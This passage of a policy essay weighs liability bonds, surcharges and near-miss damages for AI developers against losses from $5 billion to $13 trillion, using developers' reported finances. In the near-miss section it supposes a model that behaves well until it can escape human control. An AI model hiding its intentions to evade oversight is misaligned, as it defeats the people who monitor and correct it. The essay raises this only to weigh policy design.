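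The table also keeps the chance of getting caught at 10%, although a fault is harder to hide from more users. If each instance has a separate 1-in-100,000 chance of exposing the fault, the developer has about a 1% chance of getting caught with 1,000 instances, a 63% chance with 100,000, and is almost certain to be caught with a million. The sum needed to deter the developer rises from about $20 million to $32 million and then to $200 million. Because a thousandfold increase in deployment raises that sum only tenfold, a surcharge meant to deter concealment might not need to rise in proportion to footprint.

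The charge per instance would rise with the number of instances if popular models attracted more attacks, as in Nagaraj and Lee's model. If the chance of a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of instances and reaches 1% at a million, one more instance adds 20 cents a year in expected harm when there are 1,000 instances and $200 when there are a million. The other users bear half of that $200.

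### Four losses, from $5 billion to $13 trillion

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the update, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this. Although the outage did not involve an AI model, it shows how much one supplier's mistake can cost when many customers install the same faulty update at once.

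The next loss is about $20 billion in damages. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout tests whether a developer could pay this amount because it appears to be the most that insurers could cover for one company. The largest single policies are worth a few billion dollars, and a few companies combine several of them. The $20 billion is not an offer of cover, and OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks is less than a sixtieth of it.

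The third loss is the catastrophe in the insurance blueprint by Trout and colleagues, with $100 billion of direct damage and perhaps several trillion dollars of lost output. Indirect losses also exceeded the direct damage in the attacks of 11 September 2001, though on a smaller scale. The blueprint puts the total cost of those attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which the loss of life and property accounts for only $56 billion. A developer's legal bill for the catastrophe would probably be closer to the $100 billion of direct damage, because courts rarely make a wrongdoer pay for a general economic slowdown.

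The largest loss is a million deaths. US agencies put a dollar value on safety rules by asking what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would pay $13 million in total to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's recent guidance uses a value of roughly $13 million, so a million deaths would come to about $13 trillion. The blueprint gives a similar figure for Covid-19, which killed more than a million Americans and caused over $10 trillion in direct, health-related US losses. Courts might award families much less, but even $1 million per death would total $1 trillion.

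### What the leading developers have

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives its cash and short-term investments before the sale as $122 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $131 billion. The sale was expected to raise about $79.4 billion more, according to *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times), which would bring the total to around $200 billion.

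OpenAI's figures are less certain. Your AI Reference (2026), a website that gives little support for its numbers, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, but this doesn't show how much cash it has left. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the 2025 figures in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* give only orders of magnitude, but these are large enough for the comparison.

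| Developer | Cash or assets | Revenue | Market value | Spending commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $200 billion in cash and short-term investments, including the share sale | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | $1.5 trillion at the sale price | $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable |
| OpenAI | $122 billion raised in March 2026 (unconfirmed); current cash uncertain | $13 billion projected for 2025, probably much higher since | $852 billion in March 2026 (unconfirmed) | Uncertain |
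| Alphabet | Net assets in the hundreds of billions (2025) | Hundreds of billions a year (2025) | Low trillions (2025) | Includes up to $40 billion of investment in Anthropic |

Anthropic's revenue comes from Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, and Alphabet's commitment from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

On paper, Anthropic could now pay for a $20 billion disaster ten times over. In 2025, when it was valued at about $60 billion and had revenue of about $2 billion a year, Trout counted it among the start-ups that a bill of that size could plausibly bankrupt. Trout also warned that these companies would probably end up either very judgment-proof (unable to pay damages) or not at all, and that their fortunes could change quickly. Anthropic's fortunes could change again, so a regulator would have to recheck any developer's ability to pay at least every year.

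### Why market value is a poor pledge

Shares in an AI developer are weak collateral against harm from its model because they are likely to fall just when the model does serious harm. This is called wrong-way risk, the danger that collateral loses its value in the event it is meant to cover. Anthropic's market value is more than seven times its cash, but this risk makes its shares an unreliable basis for pledging far more than $200 billion.

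Suppose a developer pledges $100 billion of its own shares, and its model then does $100 billion of damage. If the shares fall by 80%, the pledge is worth only $20 billion. To be sure of $100 billion after a fall of *d*, the developer would have to pledge

$100 billion / (1 − *d*)

which is $500 billion when *d* is 80%. Even that might not be enough, because selling so many shares in a hurry would push the price down further.

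Anthropic's first day of trading showed how fast such a pledge can change in value. The shares opened 34% above the sale price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), raising the company's value from about $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion overnight. A fall of the same size in dollars would have been more than twice Anthropic's cash.

A developer can turn market value into safe collateral by selling shares. Anthropic raised its $79.4 billion by selling new shares equal to about 5% of the company, and raising another $100 billion at the same price would take just under 7%. If it put the money into government securities, a fall in its own share price would not reduce the collateral. A developer has to sell before a disaster because investors might refuse to buy afterward. Trout thinks OpenAI might be able to raise more money to pay a $20 billion bill, but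 might also go bankrupt if its backers rushed to sell.

A guarantee from another company can carry the same risk. Daily Sabah reports that Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, and that Anthropic has committed to buy about $114.5 billion of computing from Google. If Alphabet, Google's parent, guaranteed Anthropic's bond and Anthropic failed, Alphabet could lose its investment and a major customer just as it had to pay the guarantee. Alphabet is probably rich enough to bear these losses, but a smaller partner might not be.

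Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could also hurt insurers, even those with no AI policies, by setting off a wider market crash that reduces the value of their investments. They cite an estimate that AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the US stock market's returns since ChatGPT's launch. Government securities would be safer collateral, although no asset is completely safe in a large enough disaster.

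### Money already promised to others

Anthropic has contracts for $630 billion of computing, according to Tully, and must pay about $441 billion of this whether or not it uses the capacity. (The $518 billion mentioned earlier came from reports published before Anthropic's prospectus.) The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver.

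These payments fall over many years. If spread evenly over ten, the non-cancellable part would cost $44 billion a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion at a yearly rate, so it could pay its suppliers if sales held up. But most customers pay by usage and could stop at once after a serious fault. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

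In a bankruptcy, victims might have to compete with these suppliers. Suppose Anthropic had $200 billion left, owed victims $100 billion and still owed suppliers the full $441 billion. If a court treated all the claims equally, each creditor would receive about 37 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get $37 billion. They would probably get more, because suppliers could rent the capacity to someone else and claim only the difference.

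A $100 billion bond would pay the victims in full, and the suppliers would share the rest. A capital requirement would protect victims less, because commitments to pay for future services mostly don't count as debts in a company's accounts. A developer could therefore meet the requirement while owing far more in future payments than it had in cash. For a company with commitments like Anthropic's, a bond is better protection.

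### What it costs to keep $100 billion idle

Suppose a developer raises $100 billion from shareholders who expect a return of 12% a year, and holds it in government securities that pay 4%. The yearly cost is

$100 billion × (12% − 4%) = $8 billion

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. On revenue of $16.8 billion, that is an adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion, or $7.4 billion annualized. The bond would therefore cost more than the company's adjusted profit, which is calculated before some real expenses, such as paying staff in shares. A $20 billion bond would cost $1.6 billion, or about a fifth of the annualized profit.

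The 8% gap probably overstates the cost. A company that holds $100 billion in safe securities is a less risky investment, so its shareholders should accept a lower return. With a gap of 2%, the figure in the Alder and Birch example, the bond would cost $2 billion a year. A developer that already keeps large cash reserves, as Anthropic does, would also lose little by pledging money it had no immediate plans to spend.

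But Anthropic does plan to spend its money. The same $100 billion would cover more than a fifth of its non-cancellable computing contracts. Less computing power might slow its research or sales, and supporters of a surcharge might welcome that. A requirement that applied only to Anthropic would mostly help its rivals.

### The owners already have a lot to lose

Victims can't rely on a developer's market value for compensation, but owners who could lose that value have a reason to be careful. In the first section's example, owners with only $20 billion at stake rejected a $300 million safety measure against a possible $100 billion loss. Anthropic's owners had about $1.5 trillion at stake at the sale price. If they expected to bear the full $100 billion, the same measure would reduce their expected losses by $500 million a year, and they would buy it without any bond.

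This weakens the case for a surcharge on the richest developers, at least for losses of up to $100 billion. A bond could still help by making payment more certain. If it raised the chance of having to pay from 5% to 10%, the sum needed to deter misconduct would halve.

However, a high share price also increases the gain from cutting corners. Suppose skipping a month of tests would let a developer release a model ahead of its rivals and add 5% to its market value of $1.5 trillion. Its owners would gain $75 billion. If there were a 10% chance of having to pay, the payment would need to be $750 billion to deter them, nearly four times Anthropic's cash.

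Trout concludes that the race for market share is a bigger problem among the leading developers than an inability to pay, partly because their leaders believe that whoever wins the race may decide humanity's future. Trout suspects that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to carry $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion.

The thought experiment is a weaker objection to a bond than it looks, because a company that forfeits a bond loses the money, whereas it still owns any cash it must carry. But Trout is right that the formulas treat decisions as purely financial. Anthropic's founders will control 50.1% of the votes on important matters, according to Daily Sabah, so outside shareholders who feared losing a bond could not outvote them. The founders might be more careful than the shareholders, or more willing to take a risk they believed was good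 for the world.

### Paying for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil points out that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the responsible developer and exceed any plausible insurance. He proposes charging developers for near misses instead. If a model did limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

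The amount depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. To put the full $13 trillion loss on the developer, each near miss must carry damages of

$13 trillion / *k*

where *k* is the number of near misses per catastrophe. With 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, the damages would be $13 billion each, which the richest developers could post. With only ten, they would be $1.3 trillion each, which nobody could.

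This is the most promising way to use money against a loss that no developer could pay. But nobody knows *k*, and Weil concedes that the method fails if near misses are rare. A model that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, so there might be no near misses at all. Courts would also have to estimate how close each incident came to catastrophe, and a tenfold error would turn a $13 billion award into $130 billion.

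### A start-up and a conglomerate

Suppose a start-up has 10,000 instances and $1 billion in cash, and a conglomerate has a million instances and $100 billion. If a fault costs $10,000 per instance, the start-up owes $100 million and the conglomerate owes $10 billion. Each can pay with a tenth of its cash, so both can afford a bond that rises with footprint.

However, some harm doesn't depend on footprint. If one customer used the start-up's model to attack a power grid and did $20 billion of damage, the start-up could pay only a twentieth of it, while the conglomerate could pay it all. A footprint surcharge would have required the start-up to post just $100 million. Protection against this kind of harm would have to depend on what the model can do, as the EU's main test does.

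A start-up would also have little to sell. Trout notes that most of its value is in its software, its reputation and its staff's knowledge, and California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. In mid-2025 the French developer Mistral was valued at about $6 billion but had revenue of only about $30 million a year. If its engineers left after a disaster, creditors would recover much less than $6 billion.

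A conglomerate can borrow against its data centres and its income from other businesses, even if customers abandon its AI models. But it could put the models in a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary go bankrupt. A regulator would therefore need a guarantee from the parent company, or a bond that it could collect whatever happened to the subsidiary. Trout counts Musk's personal wealth as one reason why xAI seemed better able to pay in 2025 than other start-ups, but limited liability means that a rich owner, like a parent company, need not cover a company's debts.

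### Which sums are feasible?

The following table assumes that misconduct would gain the developer $1 billion and that the chance of having to pay is 10%, so deterring misconduct would take $10 billion. It also assumes that each loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year. The last column gives the total charge across all the developer's deployments.

| Loss | Enough to compensate | Enough to deter | Enough at the margin |
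|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion (CrowdStrike) | Feasible for the largest developers, but not for most start-ups | $10 billion: feasible for the largest | $5.4 million a year: feasible |
| $20 billion (Trout's test) | Feasible for Anthropic and Alphabet, and probably for OpenAI | $10 billion: feasible for the largest | $20 million a year: feasible |
| $100 billion (insurance blueprint) | Feasible for Anthropic and probably Alphabet, at a high cost; uncertain for OpenAI | $10 billion: feasible for the largest | $100 million a year: feasible for the largest |
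| $13 trillion (a million deaths) | Impossible for anyone | Feasible only through frequent near misses | $13 billion a year: doubtful |

Compensation for the $100 billion loss covers only the direct damage. No developer could also replace several trillion dollars of lost output. Five developers with a common fund would each need to post less, as long as they didn't fail together. But even a fund ten times the size of the US nuclear pool would cover only about 1% of the $13 trillion loss.

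The sums in the deterrence column are the same for the first three losses because they depend on how much the developer gains, not on how much harm it does. A developer could post them only if its gain were modest. It could not post the $750 billion needed to deter it from skipping tests to win the race, even if the resulting fault would cost no more than the CrowdStrike outage. In that case, a supervisor who could block the release would be more useful than a larger bond.

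The charge at the margin is the easiest to afford, and a start-up with few users would owe only a small part of it. If the chance of a million deaths were 1 in 1,000, the charge would be $13 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's adjusted profit but about a fifth of its revenue, so it might be able to pay by raising prices. At 1 in 100, the charge would be $130 billion, nearly twice its revenue. A developer that couldn't pay would have to withdraw the model or make it safer, which would be the right result if the estimate was sound. At 1 in 10,000, the charge would be $1.3 billion, and the developer could continue much as before. Nobody yet knows which of these probabilities is closest to the truth.
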